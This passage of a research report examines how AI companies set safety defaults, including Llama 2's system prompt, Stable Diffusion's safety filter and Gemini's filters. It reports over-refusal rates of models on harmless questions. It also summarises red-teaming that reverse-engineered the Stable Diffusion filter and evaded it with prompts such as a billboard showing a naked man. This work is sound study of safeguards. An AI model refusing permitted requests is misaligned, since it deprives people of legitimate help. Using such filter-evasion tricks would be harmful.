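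| Mistral 7B v0.1, Mistral's prompt (Röttger and colleagues) | 0.8% | 9.6% | 64% | 3.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1, Meta's prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | 0% | 5% | 65% | 20% |
| Orca 2 7B, Meta's prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | 0% | 4% | 54% | 2% |
| OpenChat 3.5-1210, Meta's prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | 0% | 1% | 58% | 3% |

Llama 2 was one of the models that least needed Meta's prompt. On Orca 2, the same prompt cut harmful answers from 54% to 2%, and the model refused only 4% of harmless questions. If Meta had shipped Llama 2 with lighter safety training, the prompt would have prevented far more harm, and developers might have complained much less about it.

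Zheng and colleagues found that Mistral 7B v0.1 answered 55% of harmful questions with a shortened version of Meta's prompt, compared with 20% with the full version. A company that trimmed its default prompt to save space could lose most of the protection without noticing.

### Other prompts that developers didn't write

By contrast, the French company Mistral released its first 7-billion-parameter chat model without a safety prompt. Röttger and colleagues asked the model harmful questions and showed the company its answers, some of which gave instructions for self-harm and violent assault. Shortly afterwards, Mistral added a note that the model was unmoderated on purpose and offered a guardrail prompt as an alternative.

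Developers who used Mistral's hosted models could turn the prompt on by setting an option called `safe_prompt` to true. Mistral's *Safe Prompt* now marks the option as deprecated and recommends Custom Guardrails instead. According to Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, these run a separate moderation model on each request, using categories and thresholds that the developer can set. Custom Guardrails give a careful team much more control than the fixed prompt did, but they require more effort from a team that hasn't thought about moderation. They also check only what goes into the model, so a harmful reply to an innocent question gets through.

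Developers have also complained about default text that had nothing to do with safety. Llama 3.1's chat template added two lines to the system prompt, giving the model's knowledge cutoff date and today's date. In yuchenlin's Hugging Face discussion *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, one developer reported "massive headaches" from the hidden prefix and wanted users to add it explicitly. Another asked how to remove it.

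Two dates are about as inoffensive as a default can be, so people were objecting to the model receiving text that developers hadn't written. That counts a little against the earlier suggestion that a silent default might outlast a visible one because nobody questions it. But only a handful of people posted, and developers who compare two versions of a template line by line are not careless. The salon engineers would probably never have noticed the dates.

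In 2025, less than two years after it shipped a default system prompt that made its model more cautious, Meta suggested one for Llama 4 that made the model less cautious. Meta presented it in the model's documentation as a way to reduce false refusals and preachy language, and developers could copy it if they wanted it.

### The filter inside Stable Diffusion

On 22 August 2022, the start-up Stability AI publicly released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Anyone could download and run it. It came with a safety filter that was on by default. The project had added the filter to its code only three days earlier, and developers could turn it off by changing one option when they loaded the model.

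Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code how it operates:

1. After Stable Diffusion makes a picture, the filter passes it to CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers. A picture and its caption get similar lists.
2. The filter compares the picture's list with 17 stored lists, each representing a forbidden concept. The comparison gives a similarity score.
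3. Each concept has its own threshold. If any score exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black image.
4. Three further lists represent especially sensitive concepts. If the picture resembles one of those, the filter lowers the thresholds for all 17.

The code contained only the numbers, not the concepts they stood for. The researchers recovered the concepts by running a long list of words through CLIP and looking for matches, much as an attacker guesses passwords. They found 15 of the 17 exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex. The three especially sensitive concepts were all depictions of children.

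The filter therefore had nothing to compare a violent picture with. The researchers easily produced pictures of people being killed, including children. They criticised this gap and the secrecy about it, because developers who don't know what a filter covers can't decide what else they need. The filter's creators replied that they had hidden the words to limit people's exposure to explicit content, and accepted that the filter was far from perfect.

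For careless developers, the secrecy about what the filter blocks may be worse than the gap in its coverage. Jachimowicz and colleagues, covered earlier, found that defaults have more influence when people read them as a recommendation. A team building a picture tool for children's stories might see the filter black out a nude, assume that its makers had dealt with unsuitable images in general, and not consider gore. Without the filter, somebody on the team might have thought to ask about unsuitable images.

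The filter also missed some of the nudity it was designed to block. Asking for a naked man often produced a black image. But when the researchers asked for a billboard above a street showing a naked man, the picture passed the filter about half the time, because the street and the billboard made it less similar to any forbidden concept. That figure comes from a single prompt chosen to evade the filter, and the researchers describe their tests as illustrative, so it doesn't show how often the filter fails in ordinary use.

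Their evidence on false alarms is just as thin. When they asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, a man or a woman. CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump close to the concepts the filter treats as indecent. Developers who ran into a false alarm like this would see a black square with no explanation they could act on.

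In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) ran a public competition to find innocent-sounding prompts that make Stable Diffusion and other image generators produce harmful pictures. One winning trick was to describe things that look like blood, such as red paint on a sleeping kitten. A user could get a picture like that by accident, and a filter that only compares pictures with sexual concepts would let it through.

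Rando and colleagues tested only what the filter blocks, not how many projects kept it. A search of public code for the option that disables the filter would find some removals but, like the code search for classifiers discussed earlier, would miss companies that keep their code private. It also would not separate careless developers from people who removed the filter because they wanted explicit pictures, and an open image generator probably attracts more such people than a customer-service chatbot does.

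### How Gemini's filters went from medium to Off

Google introduced Gemini in December 2023 with adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. A classifier on Google's servers rates the likelihood that a message or reply belongs to each category as negligible, low, medium or high. The original default blocked anything rated medium or above.

Those ratings measure how likely the content is to be unsafe, not how severe it is. In Google's example, the classifier might give "The robot punched me" a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although the slashing is worse. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* gives mild comic banter and friendly insults as examples of high probability with low severity. A default that blocks on probability alone would stop some of that banter, which is the sort of false refusal that leads developers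 to change the settings.

On 24 September 2024, Google stopped applying the filters by default to two new versions of Gemini 1.5. In *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*, Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) explained that this would let developers choose the configuration best suited to their use. They also said the new models refused less often and followed instructions better while balancing safety. The developer Simon Willison called the filter decision "a welcome change" on his blog.

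Google was slow to update its documentation. A version of its safety page from November 2025 gave medium-probability blocking as the default in one paragraph. A few lines later, it gave the default as "Block none" for newer stable models and medium blocking for the rest. Developers using the newer models who read only the first statement would have thought the filter was on by default when it was off.

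Google's current *Safety settings* page lists the default as Off for Gemini 2.5 and every later model, which Google attributes to "the model's inherent safety". In 2024, its reason was to let developers choose, but the filters were already adjustable, so that reason explains an Off default only if most developers would have chosen Off. The model's safety could better explain it, because if the model rarely produces harmful text without the filters, they mostly add false refusals, much as Meta's prompt did on Llama 2. Google's page offers no measurements to support the safety claim, so outsiders would have to test it themselves.

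Google still returns ratings for each message under "Block none", but not under "Off". With "Block none", a developer who might want a filter later could log the ratings and discover that visitors were asking about self-harm. Careless developers probably wouldn't read the ratings, but they would have them after something went wrong.

Developers could lose the filter without touching a safety setting. Google's *Safety and content filters* explains that the filters have no version numbers of their own and that Google doesn't change them for models it has already released. The default therefore depends on which model a team uses. If the salon company had built its chatbot on an early Gemini model and later switched to a newer one, perhaps to save money, it would have lost the medium-level filter. Retention is meant to capture developers' decisions, but it would have fallen to zero without any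 developer deciding to remove the filter.

### What Google kept switched on

Google has always kept a second layer of protection that developers cannot adjust, which blocks material that endangers children. Google's descriptions of this layer vary by product. The page for app developers also lists cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the core harms, and the page for cloud customers adds a filter for sensitive personal data such as identity numbers.

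This layer leaves out much of what might worry a salon. Google classes instructions for self-harm as dangerous content, an adjustable category whose filter is off unless the developer sets it. If a teenager asks the salon's chatbot about cutting herself, she depends on how the model itself responds. In a post on its cloud blog, Google recommends using both content filters and safety instructions in the system prompt, and warns that such instructions can make a model too cautious on borderline topics. A careful developer can follow that advice in a few minutes, but the salon engineers would start with neither filters nor instructions.

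Filters that developers can't adjust can also produce false refusals. In *Safety Settings Block None no longer allowing certain safe content*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro had stopped summarising podcast transcripts although every adjustable filter was set to "Block none". The thread doesn't establish whether a fixed filter was responsible, but it does suggest why fixed protections might last, since the user had no more filters to turn off and could only complain or switch to another company's model.

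### Filters that are still on by default

Microsoft's filter for customers who use OpenAI's models through Azure was still on by default in 2025, after Google had made Off the default for its newest models. The filter rates text by severity in four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and, by default, blocks prompts and replies rated medium or worse. Customers can tighten the filter or loosen it to block only the most severe content. To switch it off fully, they have to apply to Microsoft and explain their use.

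Cohere's *Safety Modes* describes a similar arrangement at a smaller company that sells language models to businesses. Developers can choose how strict the model should be, and those who don't choose get a middle setting called "CONTEXTUAL", on top of core protections that they can't change. Cohere warns that the modes aren't optimised for one of its newer models when it reasons before answering. A default can therefore stay on while its protection weakens, because the company has moved on to a kind of model that the default wasn't designed for.

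It's hard to say why Microsoft's filter lasted and Google's did not. Azure's filter may annoy people less, as the tests by Kumar and colleagues suggested, partly because its severity rating scores friendly insults low. The application form must also deter some customers from turning the filter off. And Azure sells mainly to companies, which may like being able to say that a filter is running. Without figures on how many customers apply to remove the filter, there is no way to tell how much each of these reasons matters.

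The narrowest protections have fared best. Google and Cohere still block content that endangers children, and neither offers a setting to change that. Very few legitimate products need such content, so a fixed rule interferes with few of them. Meta's prompt used a few general words to cover anything harmful, unethical or dangerous, and it interfered with questions about video games and figures of speech. Gemini's adjustable categories fall in between. A crime novelist and a school need quite different settings for violence, so any single default will be wrong for one of them.

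### Do overcautious defaults drive people to uncensored models?

A common argument against cautious defaults is that they backfire. Developers whose harmless requests keep being refused will look for an "uncensored" model, one altered to refuse little or nothing, and end up with less protection than a milder default would have given them. Llama 2, the obvious example, was notorious for refusing harmless requests, and people soon published uncensored versions of it.

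The argument matters mainly for developers who build products for others. Someone who switches to an uncensored model to write horror stories for themselves does little harm, because they were never going to ask it for anything dangerous. If the salon company switches, every visitor to its website gets a model that will help write a phishing email.

An overcautious default leads developers to switch models only if switching is easier than removing the default. Developers annoyed by Meta's prompt could delete it, and those annoyed by Stable Diffusion's filter could change an option, so neither group needed a different model. Safety training can't be removed this way because it is part of the model's parameters. With no system prompt, Llama 2 refused 14% of the harmless questions in *XSTest*, and it refused 60% of those that mention violence in a safe setting, such as a video game. Overcautious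 training is therefore a more plausible reason to switch than an overcautious prompt or filter.

Whether a default backfires also depends on how much it protects the people who keep it. Mistral's guardrail prompt cut the share of harmful questions answered from 64% to 3.5%, a gain of 60.5 points for each developer who used it. If the prompt annoyed some developers into switching to a model that answers everything, their systems would each do 36 points worse than plain Mistral. Assuming all the systems received similar traffic, the prompt would do more harm than good only if more than about 63% of developers left. For Llama 2, the prompt's measured gain was zero, so a single departure would have been enough to make it harmful. The argument that the default backfires therefore holds for Llama 2's prompt but would be wrong for the same prompt on Mistral or Orca 2.

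Direct evidence that developers switch for this reason is weak. The SentinelLABS scan found uncensored prompt templates, but nobody knows why the owners had them. One test would be to compare downloads of uncensored Llama 2 models before and after Meta dropped its prompt. The result would be noisy, since newer models were competing for the same users by then and many people wanted uncensored models from the start.

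### Better calibration as the reply

Defenders of safe defaults can answer that the problem is poor calibration, and that a protection that rarely blocks harmless requests gives nobody a reason to leave. *XSTest* partly supports this. GPT-4, a closed OpenAI service, fully refused 6.4% of the harmless questions and 97.5% of the harmful ones, and fully answered only one harmful question. Llama 2 with its prompt fully refused about six times as many harmless questions and was barely any stricter with the harmful ones. So in 2023 one company had already avoided most of the trade-off that Meta's developers were complaining about.

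Open models have since become less prone to false refusals, but they also seem to refuse fewer unsafe prompts. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested four models on 340 harmless prompts. DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% of them and Llama 3.3 refused 5.4%, but they refused only 81.3% and 83.75% of the unsafe prompts. Qwen2-VL refused the largest share of both kinds, including 90.85% of the unsafe prompts. The prompts differ from those in *XSTest*, so the percentages don't measure how far the field has moved since 2023, but these four models still showed a trade-off between avoiding false refusals and refusing unsafe prompts.

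The models almost never refused harmless prompts that expressed strong emotion, which should help the salon owner with her angry client. They still often refused requests to play a role, and prompts about alarming subjects in safe contexts or fictional characters' private details. Calibration has probably improved enough for customer-service bots but not yet for games or fiction, so developers of those have the most reason to look for an uncensored model.

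Better prompts might also narrow the trade-off. Ordinary safety prompts make a model more likely to refuse any request, so Zheng and colleagues trained a prompt to make refusal more likely for harmful requests and less likely for harmless ones. Starting from Meta's prompt, their method cut the share of harmful requests answered in one test from 10.3% to 1.4%, with no loss on a test of general helpfulness. The trained prompt consists of numbers, not words, so a vendor couldn't paste it into a chat template. The inference server would have to support it.

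Google's reason for turning off Gemini's filters is a version of the calibration reply, that the model refuses well enough without the extra layer. That may be reasonable for a model that developers use as Google ships it. It is much less reliable for an open-weight model, because ordinary fine-tuning can remove a large part of the model's refusals.

For the salon company, this could make Meta's prompt worth using. On a fresh copy of Llama 2, the prompt had drawbacks and almost no benefit. A copy that had lost many of its refusals after fine-tuning on eighteen thousand support tickets might behave more like Orca 2, where the same prompt prevented nearly all the harmful answers and caused few false refusals. Neither Zheng's team nor Röttger's tested this, but Lyu and colleagues' advice to add a safety prompt after fine-tuning rests on a similar idea. A fine-tuning library could run the refusal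 test suggested earlier and add a safety prompt to the chat template only if the model had become worse at refusing. Developers whose models still refused well would not get the prompt, so they would have no reason to complain about it.

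## How strongly do defaults steer software developers?

The histories of Llama 2's prompt and Gemini's filters show how often those defaults got in the way, but not how many developers kept them. Few researchers have run trials that give some AI developers a safe default and others an unsafe one, so any estimate of how many would keep a default has to draw on other fields. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on defaults with savers, shoppers and patients. Security researchers have studied what programmers do with settings for encryption, passwords and databases. Programmers are much more like the salon company's engineers, but the research on them has fewer experiments and more counts of what went wrong.

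### How large is the average default effect?

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. In the 38 sets with a yes-or-no outcome, uptake of an option was on average 27 percentage points higher when people had to opt out of it than when they had to opt in.

That figure is the share of people who end up with the option under opt-out minus the share who choose it under opt-in. It therefore estimates (*r* − *a*) in the earlier formula, the share who keep the protection when it is on by default minus the share who would add it unprompted. The invented figures put that difference at 70 points. At 27 points, making the same filter default-on would prevent about 14 extra percentage points of harmful replies instead of 35.

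The results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and in two the default reduced take-up. Chance accounted for only about 2% of the variation, so most of it reflects real differences between the situations. These results don't show where a safety filter would fall in that range.

An average can also mislead if researchers leave failed experiments unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this by estimating which results were missing. The check suggested that eight results with larger effects than average were missing. Adding them raised the overall effect from 0.68 to 0.80 standard deviations, a unit that compares the gap between two groups with the spread within them. The researchers advise caution about this check because the results vary so much.

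Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) suggest in *Meaningless Means #1* that large default effects are missing from the research because many researchers may not bother to test defaults when everyone already knows that they work.

### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, later revised to 0.43. In the original version, defaults had the largest effect of the nine techniques compared, at 0.62. Mertens and colleagues also estimated that about 15% of nudges would backfire.

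They found signs of publication bias, but two other teams argued that they hadn't corrected for it enough. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several models of how studies go missing. The overall effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04.

The result for defaults is much less clear than that paper's title suggests. Maier and colleagues gave no separate figure for defaults, but they did analyse nudges that change how options are arranged, a group that includes defaults. The estimated effect for this group fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one. When the researchers used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three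 to one.

The correction is open to question. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published effects are positive, while the correction methods assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If the middle of the curve is near zero, about half of all nudges must push people the wrong way, and the models imply that researchers left most of those failures unpublished. But there may be few such failures, because most nudges do very little and a few do a lot. The published data can't show which explanation is right.

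Replication Index's own estimate, from the positive results alone, is 0.37 standard deviations, with a range of 0.14 to 0.60. It measures only how strong nudges are when they push people in the intended direction, and a company that sets a default doesn't know in advance whether its default will do so.

Simmons and colleagues doubt that any single average is useful. They note that the largest effect on food choices in the Mertens data, 3.08 standard deviations, came from a study in which a cafeteria served 50% more pasta and people ate more of it. A software company can learn very little from an average that combines this result with the effects of text messages about bedtime. They recommend reading the studies closest to the decision at hand, which for AI developers are studies of other developers.

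### What happened at scale

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) analyzed trials by two American teams that test nudges for public agencies, including unpublished ones. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share who did the desired thing by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in academic journals.

The academic average was high partly because the studies were small. According to DellaVigna and Linos, a typical academic trial had 484 people in each group that received a nudge, compared with 10,006 in the government trials. They estimated that an academic trial with no significant result had only about a one in ten chance of being written up and published. In the published version of their paper, they attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed on their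 blog, Data Colada, that removing a single doubtful paper about organic bananas lowered the academic average from 8.7 to 6.4 points.

The trials don't support the conclusion that defaults would also shrink to a sixth of their published effect outside the laboratory, from 27 points to between 4 and 5. DellaVigna and Linos left default changes out of their main analysis. The two teams had tested only two, both in one trial, because the agencies' constraints largely ruled out such changes. DellaVigna and Linos give this as one reason why 1.4 points probably understates what behavioural science can do.

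The 1.4-point increase is a better guide to what Meta could achieve by reminding people about Llama Guard, because the government nudges were mostly letters and emails that simplified a message or prompted people to act. If a similar message to a thousand careless developers worked as well, about 14 more of them would install Llama Guard.

Defaults may also steer people less when they have more time to decide. *The Limits of Defaults*, a 2021 paper, reports four experiments in which defaults had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial or absent one when they had longer. The salon engineers choose most settings quickly while trying to get the chatbot working, which favours the default. If a customer complains about the filter, they will consider that setting much more carefully, and the default may no longer help.

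### Java's encryption default

Java programmers who want to encrypt data usually use a method called AES. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so the program also needs a mode, a rule for handling one block after another. The simplest mode, ECB, encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks come out identical. Somebody who steals a database of ECB-encrypted passwords can therefore see which customers share a password without decrypting anything.

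In Java, a programmer who writes only "AES" without naming an encryption mode gets ECB, and one who wants a safer mode has to write something like "AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding". The unsafe default causes no friction, because the data still comes out scrambled and the app works.

Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, measured how many developers kept the default. They downloaded 145,095 Android apps in 2012 and wrote a program to check the code of those that used cryptography. The program successfully analysed 11,748 apps, and 10,327 of them (88%) broke at least one of six basic rules for using cryptography.

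The rules cover settings with different kinds of default, which makes the results more useful than the headline figure.

| Setting | If the programmer leaves it out | Apps that got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption mode | Java picks ECB, which is unsafe | 5,656 left it out; 2,000 asked for ECB |
| Starting value for CBC, a safer mode | Android picks a random one, which is safe | 1,932 replaced it with a fixed value |
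| Secret key | Nothing, because the programmer must supply one | 3,644 wrote a fixed key into the app |

About three quarters of the apps that used ECB did so because their developers didn't specify an encryption mode. Those 5,656 apps were 48% of all the apps analysed. Some of the remaining apps probably didn't need a mode, so the default's share of the apps that needed one was probably higher. Egele and colleagues concluded that developers didn't know the default was weak, and recommended changing it.

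A safer default would have helped at most the 5,656 apps that relied on the default. The other 2,000 specified ECB explicitly, perhaps because their developers copied it from an example. Similarly, a safer default learning rate would not affect fine-tuning scripts that set their own.

The second row shows that developers sometimes override safe defaults. In nearly 2,000 apps, they replaced a random starting value with a fixed one, although they would have had the safe version by doing nothing. The random value does create work later, because the program has to save it and supply it again to decrypt the data, while a fixed value can stay in the code. Egele and colleagues describe a password manager whose developer made this mistake. Over two years, he went from ECB to CBC with a fixed starting value, and then to random values from a generator that isn't suitable for security.

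The 5,656 apps represent fewer than 5,656 decisions, because one piece of third-party code can appear in hundreds of apps. The researchers excluded 11 common libraries, but others will have remained. Shared code also lets a default reach many products through a few library authors, as a chat template does. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) add in *To Fix or Not to Fix* that studies reporting misuse in 87% to 96% of Android apps hadn't examined whether each finding was valid or severe. Egele's team did confirm several cases by hand, including a game with at least 50 million installations whose network traffic they could decrypt.

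The choice isn't necessarily permanent, either. *Tracing Cryptographic Agility in Android and iOS Apps* followed the top 2,000 apps on both systems over three years and looked at why some moved away from ECB and others moved back to it.

The Android developers also weren't careless in quite the same way as the salon engineers. They had already decided to encrypt something but got the details wrong. Their behaviour shows how strongly a default steers people who have begun to use a security tool, but it is weak evidence about people who never open one.

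### Simple libraries and unrequested security

One response to mistakes like these is to offer tools that require fewer decisions. Acar, Backes and colleagues tested this in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017). They recruited 256 Python programmers through GitHub, a code-sharing site, and assigned each a set of encryption tasks and one of five libraries. Some libraries were designed to be simple, with most technical choices already made, while others left those choices to the programmer.

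The simpler libraries stopped people from picking insecure settings, since there were fewer to pick. But many people using them still struggled because the documentation was poor, there was no example to copy, or the library didn't help with storing the secret key. Good documentation made up for a complicated library in getting code to work, but not in making it secure. In about a fifth of the working solutions, the programmer believed the code was secure when it wasn't.

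A default-on safety classifier could have a similar gap. If it didn't supply the message that a flagged customer sees, the salon engineers might leave an error code in its place and believe they had dealt with the subject.

Acar's participants knew that the task was about encryption. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues also studied programmers who weren't told to think about security. They asked 20 computer science students to write the registration part of a website, and told only half of them to store the passwords securely. Half of the students used Spring, a programming framework with ready-made tools for storing passwords safely, and the other half used a framework without such tools.

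No student stored the passwords securely without being told to, including those who had Spring's tools available. The researchers then extended the study to 40 students. Only 2 of the 20 who weren't told to store the passwords securely attempted a secure solution, compared with 14 of the 20 who were.

Some students said they would have done better work for a real company. So the researchers hired 43 freelance programmers online for a similar task and reported the results in *"If you want, I can store the encrypted password"* (2019). Like the students, the freelancers generally didn't store passwords securely unless the client asked, and some used outdated methods when they did.

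These are probably the closest measurements of *a* for careless developers. Password storage is a much better-known problem than chatbot safety, and Spring made the protection easy to use, but hardly anyone used it unprompted. The samples are small and the first two consisted of students, so the figure for AI developers could differ, but it would be surprising if many more of them added a safety classifier that nobody had requested.

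The one-sentence instruction also had a large effect, raising the share who attempted secure storage by 60 percentage points, more than twice the average default effect. But it came from the person setting the work, and the salon engineers' boss has never mentioned self-harm or phishing. The password studies also never tested a framework that stored passwords securely from the start. They show that opt-in protection did badly, which leaves a lot of room for a default to help, but they don't show how many people would have kept a secure default.

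### Three defaults that changed

Software makers have sometimes replaced an unsafe default with a safe one after many people had already built on the unsafe one. Three cases are fairly similar to the decisions that AI companies face.

| Change | Old default | New default | What it didn't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, January 2025 | Opening a model file could run a program hidden inside it | Opens only numbers and a short list of approved data types | Code that already set the option |
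| MongoDB, 2014 for its Linux packages and late 2017 for all versions | Accepted connections from any network | Accepts connections only from the same computer | Servers with an older configuration file |
| Amazon S3, April 2023 | Owners could open a new storage area to the public directly | Owners must first switch off a block | Existing storage areas |

#### PyTorch

PyTorch is the library that most researchers and many companies use to build and run neural networks. Its function for opening a saved model, `torch.load`, relies on a Python format called pickle, which can contain instructions as well as data. An attacker could therefore upload a model to a sharing site, and anyone who opened the file would run the attacker's program on their machine. An option called `weights_only` blocks most such attacks by loading only numbers, simple containers and a list of approved types. PyTorch already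 offered the option, warned from mid-2024 that it would become the default, and made it the default in version 2.6.

A lot of harmless files then stopped opening, because many saved models contain extra objects that the new default blocked, such as values from the numerical library NumPy or the whole model in Python form. The error message said developers could either approve the specific type that caused the problem, which kept the rest of the protection, or set `weights_only=False`, which would probably work but could run malicious code. It said to use the second option only with files from a trusted source.

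The second way is shorter and works for nearly any file, so it is the natural choice for someone in a hurry. Ultralytics, which makes popular software for finding objects in pictures, made that choice for its users. It wrapped the loading function so that it passes `weights_only=False` whenever the caller doesn't set that option. Developers who build on Ultralytics therefore get the old behaviour without choosing it, even with the newest PyTorch.

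Setting the option to False is reasonable for a file you saved yourself yesterday. But the line may stay in the program, and a year later somebody may use the program to open a stranger's file. If the salon engineers add the line to get one old model working, they probably won't remember to take it out.

PyTorch download counts don't show how many developers kept the new default. Searching public code for `weights_only=False` would be a start, but many people added that argument before January 2025 to silence the warning, so a researcher would need to compare each project before and after its upgrade.

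The protection was also weaker than people might expect from its name. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed that a malicious file could run code even with `weights_only` on, in version 2.5.1 and earlier. Version 2.6 had already fixed this, so people who simply upgraded got both the fix and the safer default, while those who had carefully opted in on older versions were less safe than they thought.

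#### MongoDB

For years, the MongoDB database came with no password and accepted connections from any network, so a developer who installed it on a rented server usually exposed the data to the internet. In 2014 the company changed the default settings in its official Linux packages so that only programs on the same computer could connect. It extended this to every version in late 2017, after attackers wiped tens of thousands of exposed databases early that year and demanded ransoms.

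John Matherly, who founded Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, made rough counts of open MongoDB databases around the time of the first change. He found nearly 30,000 in July 2015 and at least 35,000 that December. Many of the machines in the second count ran version 3.0, which had the safer default. He had hoped the new default would solve the problem over time, but the count suggested otherwise. He thought people might be changing the setting, or might have kept their old configuration files when they upgraded.

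His scans show that many people had dropped the default, probably because, as with Ollama, a website on a separate server can't connect until somebody changes the setting. They don't show that the default failed. Like the Ollama scans, they counted only the people who had dropped it, and MongoDB was growing quickly, so the share of exposed databases could have fallen while their number rose.

A better default can't fix old configuration files. MongoDB's new default applied only to developers who had set nothing, so those who had copied the old settings into a file kept them. AI teams also carry old settings forward when they copy a system prompt or a server's start command from one project to the next.

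#### Amazon S3

Amazon's S3 service stores files in containers called buckets. Buckets were private by default from the beginning, and the well-known leaks happened because owners had granted access to everyone, often by mistake. Amazon responded by adding Block Public Access, a setting that overrides any such grant. In April 2023 it began turning the setting on by default for every new bucket. The setting was already on by default for buckets that people created through Amazon's website, so the change mainly affected buckets created by programs.

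Amazon's default block on public buckets combined a default with friction, like Azure's content filter, but no one at Amazon has to approve a request. An owner who wants a public bucket switches off the block and then grants access. That takes a minute or two, which someone who wants to host public pictures for a website will do, while someone who tries to grant public access by accident gets an error.

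Datadog sells tools for monitoring cloud services. Its *State of Cloud Security* (2024) reported that the block covered 79% of its customers' buckets, up from 73% a year earlier, and attributed the rise to the new default and wider awareness. But the share of buckets that were public stayed at about 1.5%. The comparison isn't clean, because both measurements came after April 2023 and customers who pay for security monitoring are more careful than most.

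The flat 1.5% could mean that the default did little. It could also mean that the buckets still public were old ones, which the change didn't touch, or ones made public on purpose, which it wasn't meant to stop. Amazon has the records for a better test, which would follow only new buckets and count how many became public by accident before and after April 2023.

### When did the defaults hold?

The defaults that developers kept had no visible effect on their work. The clearest example is Java's encryption mode, which was the wrong default, but nobody had a reason to change it. MongoDB's local-only setting probably lasted for everyone who ran the database and the website on one machine. Developers changed it when they needed a connection that it blocked.

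The effect of a default also depended on how much protection the easiest override removed. PyTorch let developers approve a single type or turn the check off entirely, and turning it off was easier. MongoDB developers could allow one trusted address, but allowing all of them took less thought. A company that ships a safety classifier by default faces the same design choice. If a pharmacy's chatbot keeps triggering the medical advice category, the error message could identify that category and offer to switch off only that one. If the easiest fix is to remove the whole classifier, the pharmacy also loses the self-harm category.

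An intermediary between a tool and the developers who use it can undo a default for everyone downstream at once, as Ultralytics did. AI development has many such intermediaries, including people who repackage models, write tutorials and publish ready-made containers. A default in vLLM or a chat template depends on these intermediaries to support it or at least leave it alone.

Finally, a changed default mostly protects new projects. This limit matters less in AI than in databases, because teams replace their models every year or so and may adopt new settings when they do. But switching models can also remove a protection, as it did for developers who moved to a newer Gemini.

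### Where the comparison breaks down

Customers can't see whether a programmer chose a good encryption mode, but they notice when a safety filter blocks a legitimate message, such as the salon owner's message about her highlights. None of the encryption or password studies involved a protection that irritated customers. The PyTorch and MongoDB defaults are closer, since they did block legitimate work, but those failures tended to appear immediately, while the developer was watching, and one fix solved the problem. A filter blocks legitimate messages now and then for as long as the product runs, and each complaint gives the developer another reason to turn it off. Retention figures from security software, if anyone had them, would therefore probably overestimate how often developers keep a chatbot filter on.

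Security settings are also more likely than content filters to have one answer that suits nearly everyone. Almost no ordinary program needs ECB, so Java's designers could have picked a safer mode without knowing anything about the apps. The right threshold for a filter, as with Gemini's adjustable categories, depends on who the customers are. Endorsement, where people keep a default because they take it as expert advice, may therefore be weaker for filters, since developers have little reason to think a stranger knows better than they do how their customers talk.

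The person harmed may be different too. If the salon company leaks its client list, it loses clients and perhaps pays a fine, but if its chatbot writes a convincing phishing email, the victim is a stranger who will never learn where the text came from. Programmers neglected password storage even though a leak would have hurt the company they were working for, and they have even less reason to protect people who aren't their customers.

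Some AI protections, however, resemble a secure library. A fine-tuning library that averages parameters, or adds fifty refusals at the end of training, would give the salon engineers a model that does the same job and answers fewer harmful requests. If false refusals stayed low, the engineers would have as little reason to change the default as Android developers had to look up encryption modes, and the evidence from Java suggests that at least about half would never change the setting. Classifiers that scan every message are more like MongoDB's local-only connections, which worked until they interfered with developers' work.

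## Do warnings, access gates and extra steps change what developers do?

Developers will look for a way to turn off a default that hinders them, and a company can make that harder. It can also put an obstacle in front of an unsafe act that no default covers, such as publishing a password. These obstacles differ in what they require of the developer.

| What the developer must do | Example | How it should work on a careless developer |
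|---|---|---|
| Read something | A warning that appears when code uses weak encryption | Points out a risk they hadn't thought about |
| Justify something | A box asking why they want to publish a secret key | Makes them stop and look for a reason, which they may not have |
| Wait for someone | An application to switch off a hosted filter | Makes keeping the protection quicker than removing it |
| Type something awkward | A flag with "dangerously" in its name | Makes it hard to pick the unsafe option by accident |

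Hostile developers will read the warning, make up a reason and type the flag that overrides it. Only an application process can stop them, and only where a company runs the model itself and can refuse access.

### A warning inside the library

Programmers often pick weak encryption without knowing it, as the Android apps showed. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) tested whether a warning would help by changing PyCrypto, a Python encryption library, to print a message whenever a program used a weak method. The message included the file and line, an explanation of the risk, safer code to copy, and instructions for switching the warning off.

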